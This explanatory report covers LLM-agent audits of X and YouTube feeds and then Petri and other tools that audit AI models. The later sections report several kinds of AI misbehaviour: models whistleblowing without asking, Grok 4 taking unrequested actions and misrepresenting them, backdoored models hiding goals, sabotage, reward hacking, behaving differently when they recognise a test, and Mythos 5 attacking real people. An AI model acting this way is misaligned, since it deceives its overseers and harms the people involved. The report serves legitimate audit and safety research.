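Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in an account's feed. S is a signal, a trait that the platform can see or infer, such as a stated age. The behavior policy, π, is the rule by which an account reacts to posts. E is the expected value, or the average over many accounts. Δ is the average outcome for accounts that show the signal s₁ minus the average for accounts that show s₀, when both groups follow the same behavior policy. If toxic posts made up 6% of the feed for accounts with a stated age of 55 and 5% for accounts with a stated age of 25, and all the accounts followed the same policy, Δ would be one percentage point. In an ordinary audit, the two groups also follow different policies, so the difference combines the effect of the signal with the effect of the behavior.

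Accounts with the same policy can still act differently. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts in the first session, those accounts will like different posts, and the feeds may drift further apart. The formula includes this drift in X's response to age, because the stated age caused it.

### How the team built and ran the accounts

The behavior policy in this audit was a prompt that described a persona to GPT-4o. The team drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city at random, in proportions based mainly on US Census data. For political outlook, the team assigned each persona to one of the nine groups into which the Pew Research Center sorts Americans by their values, and included Pew's description of that group in the prompt.

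The draw produced eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones. Four of the eight belonged to the "Outsider Left", a young group with little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. Three of the six belonged to the "Ambivalent Right", a group where more people felt coldly than warmly toward Donald Trump. No persona belonged to the "Stressed Sideliners", the politically disengaged group that makes up 15% of American adults.

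The team planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of the 14 personas. Of each 80, 20 were controls, 20 showed X an age different from the persona's, 20 a different gender, and 20 a different location. The team changed age through the birth date entered at registration, gender through the display name, and location by routing the account's traffic through a home internet connection in another state. For one persona, GPT-4o always acted as a man from Arizona aged 30 to 49, but 20 of the accounts were to give X the birth date of someone over 65.

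The paper's abstract gives the number of accounts as 1,120, but only 826 ran, an average of fewer than 15 per group. According to an appendix, many accounts failed X's verification when the team tried to create them. Losing accounts made the estimates less precise, but it probably did not favor any group, because the accounts within a group were interchangeable. The median account was active for 12 days, and the number of active days did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

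Before the audit began, GPT-4o chose accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. Each account was then scheduled for eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long. Four sessions used the For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four used the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. For every post, the software sent GPT-4o the text, the author's name, and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. The model repeated the post, explained its reaction, and chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. GPT-4o was prompted to choose something other than ignoring at least once every five posts, but it had no memory of earlier posts.

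The log contains 243,259 decisions. The model opened the replies in 57% of them, ignored the post in 37% and liked it in 6%. It followed an author only 13 times, so the Following feeds depended almost entirely on the choices it had made at the start.

### How the For You feed differed from the Following feed

A classifier called Detoxify scored each post for toxicity. The team used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to find political and polarizing posts, and checked its labels against human labels for 200 posts. A post counted as left-leaning or right-leaning only if it clearly took a position, and as polarizing only if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict.

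The amplification ratio compares the two feeds:

A = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

The team averaged each account's daily shares over its active days and then averaged across accounts, so an account that ran for 20 days counted the same as one that ran for ten. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were amplified by 39.2% in the For You feed. They therefore made up about 5.4% of the For You feed (3.9% × 1.392), or about one post in 18, compared with one in 26 in the Following feed.

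The table gives the results for all six kinds of content, with the For You shares calculated in the same way.

| Kind of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
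| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but political posts had the largest increase in percentage points because they were already so common. The intervals for left-leaning posts and widely followed authors include zero, so these two results could be due to chance.

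The averages hide large differences between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts (95% interval) | Right-leaning accounts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18.1% (+13.1% to +24.5%) | +8.7% (+2.1% to +17.8%) |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% (+11.5% to +34.2%) | +24.5% (+16.2% to +37.2%) |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (−10.9% to +8.9%) | −17.0% (−28.5% to −5.5%) |
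| Toxic | +80.3% (+50.4% to +109.7%) | −4.0% (−16.7% to +12.0%) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% (+26.6% to +46.6%) | +25.8% (+14.7% to +43.1%) |
| By widely followed authors | −11.0% (−12.8% to −9.0%) | +38.4% (+30.3% to +46.8%) |

The For You feed gave extra right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, in about the same proportion. This suggests that it wasn't simply giving people more of what they agreed with. Toxic posts increased only for left-leaning accounts. Both results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. However, the intervals are based on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, and intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow.

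A percentage increase also depends on the starting point, which the paper does not give separately for the two sides. If we assume that the accounts were split eight to six, like the personas, we can make a rough estimate from the two tables: toxic posts rose from about 3.5% to 6.3% of the feed for left-leaning accounts and stayed between 4% and 4.5% for right-leaning ones. Different starting points therefore don't fully explain the difference in toxicity.

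By the same calculation, the share of widely followed authors fell from about 80% to 71% for left-leaning accounts and rose from about 44% to 61% for right-leaning ones. The right-leaning accounts had followed less popular authors, and the For You feed brought both groups closer to the same mix, so X's ranking may not have treated the two sides in opposite ways.

Right-leaning posts appear to have outnumbered left-leaning ones, by roughly 14% to 8%, even in the Following feeds of left-leaning accounts. This may reflect what people posted after Trump's victory, errors in the labels, or the suggestions from which GPT-4o chose whom to follow. If those suggestions already leaned right, the Following feed was not a neutral baseline, and comparing the two feeds would miss part of X's influence.

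### Whether age, gender or location changed the feed

For the demographic tests, the team subtracted the share of toxic posts in the Following feed from the share in the For You feed. On many days an account saw no toxic posts in its Following feed, so calculating a ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

X's responses to the three traits averaged close to zero across all the personas. The team made 18 estimates, one for each combination of the three traits and six kinds of posts, and two were significant at the usual 5% level. Showing X an older age increased the gap between the feeds' shares of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and showing a more urban location reduced the gap for polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and gender had no significant effect on any kind of post.

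An average near zero can hide opposite effects. If an older stated age raises the share of toxic posts by two points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average is zero even though X responds to age in both cases. The team therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately, which produced 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 coefficients. About 13 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and the team found 26. Joint tests also showed that, for each of the six kinds of post, the 42 effects could not plausibly all be zero. The evidence was strongest for left-leaning posts, with seven significant effects compared with about two expected by chance.

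Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because they tested many hypotheses with few accounts. They rely on the joint tests and advise against drawing conclusions from any single coefficient.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the count of 26. The tests overlap, since every right-leaning post is also a political one. The three comparisons for each persona also share a control group, so if those 20 or fewer control accounts happened to get an unusual feed, age, gender and location could all appear to matter. One persona's location was changed from California to California. Because the team assigned internet connections by state, X probably detected no change, and any significant effect of location for that persona would presumably be a false positive.

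If X does respond to the same trait in opposite ways for different users, an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular group. But this audit is too small to identify such groups.

### What could have distorted the results

Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o did not have to imitate people perfectly, because the demographic comparison only needs accounts that all follow the same policy and behave realistically enough for X to personalize their feeds. If GPT-4o likes too many posts about pets, it does so in every group, and the effect disappears when the auditor subtracts one group's results from another's, provided the effect is the same size in both. That condition would fail if, for example, X used stated age only for accounts that seldom liked anything.

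The model's habits are a bigger problem for the amplification figures, because its reactions affect what the For You feed shows. The model opened the replies to more than half of the posts it saw, which few people do, and X may have treated this as a sign of interest. A left-leaning persona that opened the replies to hostile posts could then have received more of them, which might explain part of the 80% increase in toxic posts.

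On the first day, when X had little data about the accounts, amplification was already +29.8% for right-leaning posts, −21.7% for left-leaning posts and +37.9% for toxic posts. Over the whole audit, the figures for right-leaning and left-leaning posts moved closer to zero, while the figure for toxic posts barely changed. GPT-4o's reactions are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the political skew, although its initial choice of accounts to follow may have contributed.

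Every account was new, and X may rely more on a stated age or location when it has little other information about a user. The audit also took place in the weeks after a presidential election, when political posts were unusually common. The percentages may not apply to long-time users, or to periods with fewer political posts.

The two feeds also draw on different posts, since the Following feed shows only posts by accounts the user follows, while the For You feed adds posts by strangers. The amplification ratio therefore measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of reordering the same posts. This makes it useful to a user deciding which feed to read, but weaker evidence about the ranking formula.

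Because each account used both feeds, a like in one could also have changed the other. This would probably make the feeds more alike, so the true amplification could be larger than reported. To check for this, the team compared results for the first day, the first week, the first two weeks and the full period. The estimates settled after the first week, which the team takes as a sign that the effect was small. But each period included the earlier ones, and the median account was active for only 12 days, so the last two periods contained mostly the same data and were bound to give similar results.

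### How closely agents imitate people

The audit of X did not compare the agents with real users. Demolin (2026) made such a comparison on YouTube in a master's thesis at the University of Louvain, *L'Illusion du Jumeau Numérique* ("The Illusion of the Digital Twin"). Thirty-four people answered questions about their viewing habits and their attitude toward AI. Demolin turned each person's answers into a persona for Mistral Small 3.2, a small language model, which browsed YouTube as that person's double. Later, each person saw the first five lists of recommendations that their double had received and chose a video from each. This produced 170 pairs of choices, in which a person and their double had chosen from the same list.

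The double and the person chose the same video 25 times, or 14.7% of the time, compared with about 7.9% expected by chance. But a program that always picked the first video on the list, without using a persona, would have matched 24 times. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.05.

The doubles did reproduce people's preference for the top of the list. The average position of the chosen video was 5.45 for people and 5.46 for doubles. Demolin suggests that people choose from the top to avoid scrolling, while language models give extra weight to whatever comes first in a prompt. Over five choices, people picked videos from about four different channels on average, and their doubles from about three.

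Demolin also reports that the doubles matched people critical of AI more often (20%) than people who favored it (11.4%). The thesis gives two p-values for this comparison, one barely significant and the other not significant, so the result deserves little weight.

The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. Participants saw an imitation of YouTube and could not watch the videos, and each persona consisted mostly of the participant's opinion of AI. Requiring the model to choose exactly the same video is also a strict standard, since a person might choose differently from the same list on another day. A stronger model with a fuller description of the person might do better.

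The narrow range of channels raises a problem that Demolin calls "probe bias". If an agent keeps choosing the same few channels, its recommendations may narrow because of its own habits rather than because YouTube traps people in a bubble. Demolin recommends treating such agents as simulations of an extreme user. In the audit of X, this bias threatens claims about what a typical left-leaning person sees more than it threatens the demographic tests, because every group in those tests had the same habits.

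The agents in the thesis ran on software that Timmers, Vande Kerckhove and Dessain had developed for auditing YouTube and described in *TRACE* (2026). In a demonstration, they ran 100 agents for each of three personas: pro-Israel, pro-Palestine and neutral. All the agents first watched the same 15 videos, then chose 50 more. The pro-Israel agents chose videos consistent with their persona 94% of the time, and the pro-Palestine agents did so 93% of the time. Most people with those views would probably be less consistent.

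TRACE includes some ways to deal with this. An agent can switch between several personas to represent a person with mixed interests, or change persona partway through. Researchers can also run agents that choose at random and compare the recommendations they receive with those the persona-driven agents receive, to estimate how much of a change in recommendations comes from the agents' choices.

Timmers and colleagues report that each agent cost less than $0.01 for the language model and $0.10 for an internet connection that made the agent look like a home user. All 300 agents therefore cost about $33, not counting equipment or staff time. An ordinary desktop computer could run ten at once. Morosini and colleagues do not report the cost of their audit, in which a larger model explained its reaction to every post.

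Research on simulated social networks gives similar reasons for caution. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites findings that agents may vary less than people and that even improved agents remain "recognizably unhuman". According to *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), researchers cannot assume that agents react to posts for the same reasons as people. An agent that matches people's average behavior might therefore respond differently from them when a platform changes its design.

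One remedy is to train agents on real behavior instead of describing a person in a prompt. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) creates personas for short-video apps through automated interviews and analysis of real users' activity, then trains agents on that activity. This should make the agents more realistic, but it requires detailed records from real people, and researchers often use artificial accounts to avoid collecting such records.

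### AuditAgent and its three tests

An agent has to find the right button on the page as well as decide how to react to a post. *AuditAgent*, a paper by Su, Chen and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proposes agents that learn from a demonstration. The auditor performs basic actions such as searching, scrolling and opening a video. The agent records where each button is on the screen, what it looks like and where it sits in the structure of the page, so that it can find the button again after a redesign. A language model decides which content suits the agent's assigned interests.

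AuditAgent then applies up to three tests to the recommendations. To detect a filter bubble, it counts the recommendations on the agent's chosen topic before and after the agent has watched a lot of content on that topic. If the count rises from 10 to 40 out of 100, the score is 0.30. The system reports a filter bubble when the score exceeds a set threshold.

The test for unfairness has an agent watch equal amounts of two topics, such as serious technology and scientific rumors, then compares the topics' shares of the recommendations. Baumann and colleagues recorded TikTok feeds with 49% gaming and 18% food. Those feeds would score 0.31 on this measure, whatever caused the gap.

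The third test checks whether the platform misuses personal data after a user has turned off personalization. If the mix of topics stays nearly the same, the platform may still be using the data. AuditAgent measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. If a feed changes from 60% sports and 40% news to 20% sports and 80% news, the divergence is about 0.38. A value close to zero triggers a warning. But a person with very common interests might get nearly the same feed without any personalization, so an auditor would also need an account with no history for comparison.

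Su and colleagues describe the system but report no audit results and do not specify the thresholds, so it is unclear how often the tests raise false alarms or whether the agents behave more like people than scripts do. There is more evidence that language models can be used this way on live platforms than that AuditAgent works. For example, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to predict how accounts with assigned topics and stances would interact with real TikTok videos.

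### Effects on people who did not agree to take part

Agents on a live platform can spare human volunteers from watching harmful content, as Timmers and colleagues emphasize. But the agents interact with people who have not agreed to join a study. The agents on X posted nothing, and Morosini and colleagues obtained an exception from their research ethics board for the experiment. They also worked with a law clinic on the legality of collecting the data.

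Still, the agents liked posts 14,095 times, an average of about 17 per account. Each like could raise the like count that other users see and affect what X recommends to them. This is a tiny amount of activity for a platform of X's size, but a few artificial likes could matter to a post that has hardly any. An auditor could reduce the effect by having agents like only posts that are already popular, though this would make the agents' behavior less realistic.

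The team also tried to keep X from detecting the accounts. It added pauses like those of a person browsing, used home internet connections, created the accounts gradually and automated the email checks that unlocked suspended accounts. Without such measures, an audit may lose much of its data, as the TikTok team did. But people who run networks of fake accounts for propaganda or fraud use similar methods, and a platform cannot easily tell a researcher's accounts from theirs.

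Morosini and colleagues suggest letting future agents write posts and replies, which would give the algorithm more information about each persona. They acknowledge that this would need much stricter ethical review, since real users could end up arguing with a persona. They also propose that platforms test new algorithms on agents in a closed copy of the service. Such tests would affect nobody outside the copy, but independent researchers would need the company's permission to run them.

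## Petri and other AI agents that audit AI models

The agents on X could only read posts and react to them. When the system under audit is a language model, an agent can question it, follow up on an answer, or invent a situation and record what the model does. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool that automates this kind of audit.

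### How a Petri audit works

A person first writes a seed, which is a description of a scenario in ordinary language. One built-in seed tests whether a chatbot flatters a user who is having a manic episode. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the software's documentation, describes how a language model called the auditor then invents the user and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The auditor sends a message to the model under test, called the target, reads the reply and writes the next message, for up to 30 turns. It can also return to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction.

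In many scenarios the target has a job to do, such as sorting a company's email with tools for searching and sending messages. The tools are imaginary. When the target requests a search, the auditor makes up the results, so researchers don't have to build a fake company and fill it with documents. In one example from an unofficial summary of the technical report, *Petri*, this cut the work of recreating an earlier test from more than an afternoon to about 15 minutes.

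A third model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy. The current version has 38 built-in dimensions. The judge also writes a justification for each score, citing particular messages. A person can then sort the conversations by score and read the worst.

### What the first study found

For Petri's release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models from several companies. The audit found problems in all of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025). On an overall measure of misaligned behavior, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, at about 0.15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Scores for deceiving the user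 were much lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at about 0.07.

Researchers write seeds to bring out bad behavior, so a model's score depends on which seeds they include. A score of 0.44 therefore does not mean that the model misbehaves in 44% of its conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls the choice of seeds largely arbitrary and treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

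Individual conversations showed that some models, while doing routine work for a fictional company, came across evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it without asking anyone. An overall score would hide this behavior. To find out why it happened, Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time, much as Morosini and colleagues changed one trait of an account on X. The models tried to report wrongdoing less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, when the company's leaders were not involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score for whistleblowing, about 0.8, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25.

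Some models also tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding more to the familiar plot of a corporate scandal than to any harm. A model that behaves this way in a real company could leak private information over a misunderstanding.

### Later versions and outside users

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each seed on each model with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which produced 362 conversations per model. Three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions nobody had requested and misrepresented them when the user asked.

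In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops software for testing AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri 3.0, the current version, was released at the same time. Researchers can now adjust the auditor and the target separately, and can use a companion tool, Bloom, to measure a single behavior in depth.

Meridian Labs develops Petri with a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

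### How often agents find planted faults

An ordinary audit cannot show how many of a model's faults it missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. The researchers who audited a simulated copy of Twitter avoided this problem by using an algorithm they already knew. Similarly, researchers can plant a fault in a language model and see whether an auditor finds it.

In July 2025 Anthropic published tests of three auditing agents on models with planted faults. One agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the goal in 13% of single runs, and when it failed, it had often fixed on an early hypothesis. The rate rose to 42% when a "super-agent" combined the findings of many runs, according to VentureBeat.

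Pooling runs helps when they fail in different ways. If runs were independent, four would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), but runs of the same agent tend to repeat the same mistakes. The auditor would also have to recognize which of the four was right.

Another agent built tests for behaviors that the researchers specified. The test correctly distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it in 88% of the agent's runs. The remaining agent, which worked much like Petri, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to find them. According to VentureBeat, the test-building agent had trouble with subtle faults, such as deliberately doing poor research, and with a model that wrote software to pass particular tests without solving the problem. These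 faults are especially worrying because the work can look fine.

Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model while developing the investigating agent, so the 13% and 42% may be too favorable. The agent's most useful tools searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity, and most outsiders don't have access to either.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give a better idea of what an outsider could find. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training methods for each behavior, producing 56 models, and trained every model not to admit its behavior when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

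The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in more than 50% using the best tools, which had a helper model write many varied prompts and did not need access to the target's internals. Tools that examined internals were less successful overall, which is encouraging for outside auditors. For some faults, though, internal access made a large difference. In one group of models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the agent never found the behavior through conversation but found it 88% of the time with a tool that interprets internal activity.

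Allowing the agent ten guesses was generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to find out which one was correct. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, so it may not apply to faults that arise by accident. On the other hand, the agent often used its evidence poorly. It sometimes used a productive tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary chat, or saw the hidden behavior and dismissed it as incidental. A person reading the same conversations might have solved some of those cases.

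An outsider may also never create the situation in which a fault appears. For another experiment, Anthropic trained models to delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers during the company's internal work, but generally not elsewhere. Someone testing such a model from outside could hold thousands of conversations without seeing any sabotage.

### What scale buys

Petri needs no volunteers, phones or artificial social media accounts, so most of its running cost comes from using the models. Meridian Labs does not give a price per conversation, but it warns that a full audit takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount. The auditor model usually accounts for the largest share of the cost because it processes the whole conversation again at every turn, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*.

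Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the auditor rereads the whole conversation every turn, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000 tokens over 30 turns. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this costs about $1.40 per conversation, or $240 for 170 seeds, not counting the auditor's own writing, the target and the judge. Stopping after 15 turns would reduce the auditor's reading to 120,000 tokens, about a quarter as much.

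Low cost matters most when faults are rare. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, an audit with 362 conversations has a 70% chance of missing it (0.999^362 ≈ 0.70). An auditor needs about 3,000 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%. Agents can hold that many far more easily than people can, but running the same seeds again won't reveal a fault that only appears in situations the seeds don't cover. Anthropic acknowledged that the original 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases.

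Agents also make it practical to repeat an audit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that a test before release captures a system at only one moment. Outsiders could run the same sycophancy seeds before and after every update to catch a change like the flattery that followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Comparing an older model with a newer one is only fair if both are scored the same way. Meridian Labs advises auditors who change the scoring instructions to run the audit again on both models. By then the older model's developer may have withdrawn it, so auditors should keep the original conversations for a new judge to score.

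### Whether the judge is right

People can disagree about whether a compliment is sycophantic or polite, and a judge model may not give the same answer twice. Meridian Labs warns that a weak judge can produce enough random variation to hide real differences between models. It recommends using the strongest judge available, running each scenario several times, and checking whether the auditor did its job properly before trusting the target's score.

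The *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which describes a similar tool called SimpleAudit, offers some evidence that these methods work. With reliable combinations of judge and auditor, a randomly chosen unsafe model scored worse than a randomly chosen safe one in 89% to 100% of comparisons. After ten runs, the scores were stable to within about one point out of 100. Petri passed the same checks. However, differences between the target models explained only about half of the variation in scores, so the score from a single run is weak evidence.

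Repeated runs reduce random error but not a consistent bias, such as a judge always mistaking a fluent apology for honesty. People who read only the conversations with the worst scores will catch false alarms but not the failures that the judge missed, so they also need to read a random sample of conversations with good scores.

### Blind spots that the models share

The auditor, the target and the judge may all make the same factual error. If all three treat a piece of bad medical advice as correct, the auditor won't challenge it and the judge won't mark it down. Park and colleagues' shopping experiment had this weakness because it used Gemini 2.5 models throughout. A judge might also score models from its own company more leniently.

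Petri's users can choose auditors and judges from different companies, as Anthropic did in January 2026. When the judges disagree, a person can review the conversation. Even when they agree, they may share a mistake, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Ordinary users can help by describing how a chatbot misled or insulted them. An auditor can turn such a description into a seed that no model would have suggested.

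### A developer's tool that tests its own products

In the first study, an Anthropic tool gave an Anthropic model the best overall score. The company had chosen the seeds, the scoring dimensions and the judge, so readers had good reason to be skeptical even if everyone involved was honest.

Some of the results were unflattering to Anthropic. Claude Opus 3 had one of the two highest scores for sycophancy, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the model most inclined to whistleblow. Anyone can inspect the code, write new seeds and repeat the comparison. Anthropic said it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see the results as neutral and credible.

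The handover gave Petri an independent maintainer, but audits that use it may still not be independent. The example commands in Meridian Labs' documentation still use Claude models as both auditor and judge. The built-in seeds are also public, so developers could make the superficial fixes that Casper and colleagues warned about. An outside auditor can reduce both problems by choosing other models and keeping some seeds secret until the audit is over.

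### The API and the product

Anthropic ran the first study through public APIs. People who use a chatbot app get the model with a system prompt and perhaps a memory of earlier chats, a search tool or a filter that blocks some answers. A filter can make the app safe even if the model behaves badly through the API, and a system prompt can cause bad behavior in the app that does not appear through the API. An API audit therefore measures the model that software developers build on, and its results may not apply to the finished product.

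Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that brings tests closer to real use by running them with a product's actual system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code for audits of reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose. The audit's conversations then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the earlier, less realistic audits were apparently roughly accurate on this one behavior.

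Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the system prompts and software, which many companies keep private. Even with Dish, an audit would not reproduce the memories a product has built up about a particular person, or the effects of an A/B test.

### Models that recognize a test

A housing audit works because the landlord believes the tester is a real applicant, but language models increasingly recognize when a conversation is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Other companies' models show similar signs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning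 that a monitor was watching.

Recognition weakens an audit if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model lies in 10% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it identifies as tests, and that it identifies 90% of the audit's conversations. The audit will then measure

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

This estimate is less than a fifth of the true rate. A larger audit would make it more precise without correcting the error. Comparisons between versions are also unreliable, because a lower score after an update could mean that the new model lies less or that it is better at spotting tests. Anthropic warned of this problem in the first Petri study, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score, tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

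It is harder to measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior than to measure the recognition itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect in one case by adding a sentence to a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Models may also behave differently when they only suspect a test than when someone tells them about it, as in this experiment.

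In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to connect its recognition of a test to its behavior. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a stricter measure than AISI's 96%, which counts every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's results.

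More realistic tests are a partial solution. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds that had led to implausible conversations and added a classifier that sends the auditor's unrealistic messages back for revision. Together, these reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Some target models also took less unrequested initiative, but they may not have behaved better, because the opportunities to misbehave now appeared later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them. The classifier also cannot detect a model's unstated suspicions.

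A test can still provide evidence of bad behavior when the model suspects it is being tested. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. Good behavior is much less informative when the model suspects a test, because the model might act differently when it sees no sign of one.

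AISI expects oversight to become harder in other ways too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations of AI systems might change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

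### Proposals for public oversight

Several groups want people outside AI companies to use AI agents for continuing oversight. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab launched in 2024, proposes to build and publish AI tools for understanding other AI systems, so that outsiders can check the tools as well as use them. It has trained investigator agents that search for inputs that make a model show a specified behavior. Its program Docent helps people search and summarize large collections of agents' records, which could reduce how much people have to read in a Petri audit.

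*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that oversight must continue after release, because tests before release can't show how a system will behave among real people and competition pushes companies to release quickly. It also warns that auditors may blame a model for failures caused by incorrect use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues for independent certification. It says that there is little infrastructure for observing systems in use and that most evaluations measure a model's outputs instead of their effects on people.

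Petri does not solve that last problem, since its users are simulated and nobody acts on the target's advice. Agents could run the same scenarios every week and alert people to a change, while reports from actual users would show whether anyone had been harmed. Open-source software also doesn't give outsiders the right to use a company's model. Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, even though an audit of harmful behavior may require such requests.

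## X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate and American law on scraping

A company that dislikes an audit can block the auditor's accounts, and in the United States it can also sue. On July 31, 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and misinformation online. X claimed losses of at least tens of millions of dollars. CCDH had counted posts without testing X's algorithm, but it had collected its data with methods auditors also use.

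A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in March 2024. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard arguments on September 30, 2026. The court had not ruled by early December, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page kept by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports CCDH in court.

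### What CCDH collected and published

When CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms of service that prohibited scraping without the company's consent. For *Toxic Twitter*, a report published in February 2023, it used a tool that runs searches through Twitter's search function and saves the results. It gathered 9,615 public tweets from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after bans, and estimated that these accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

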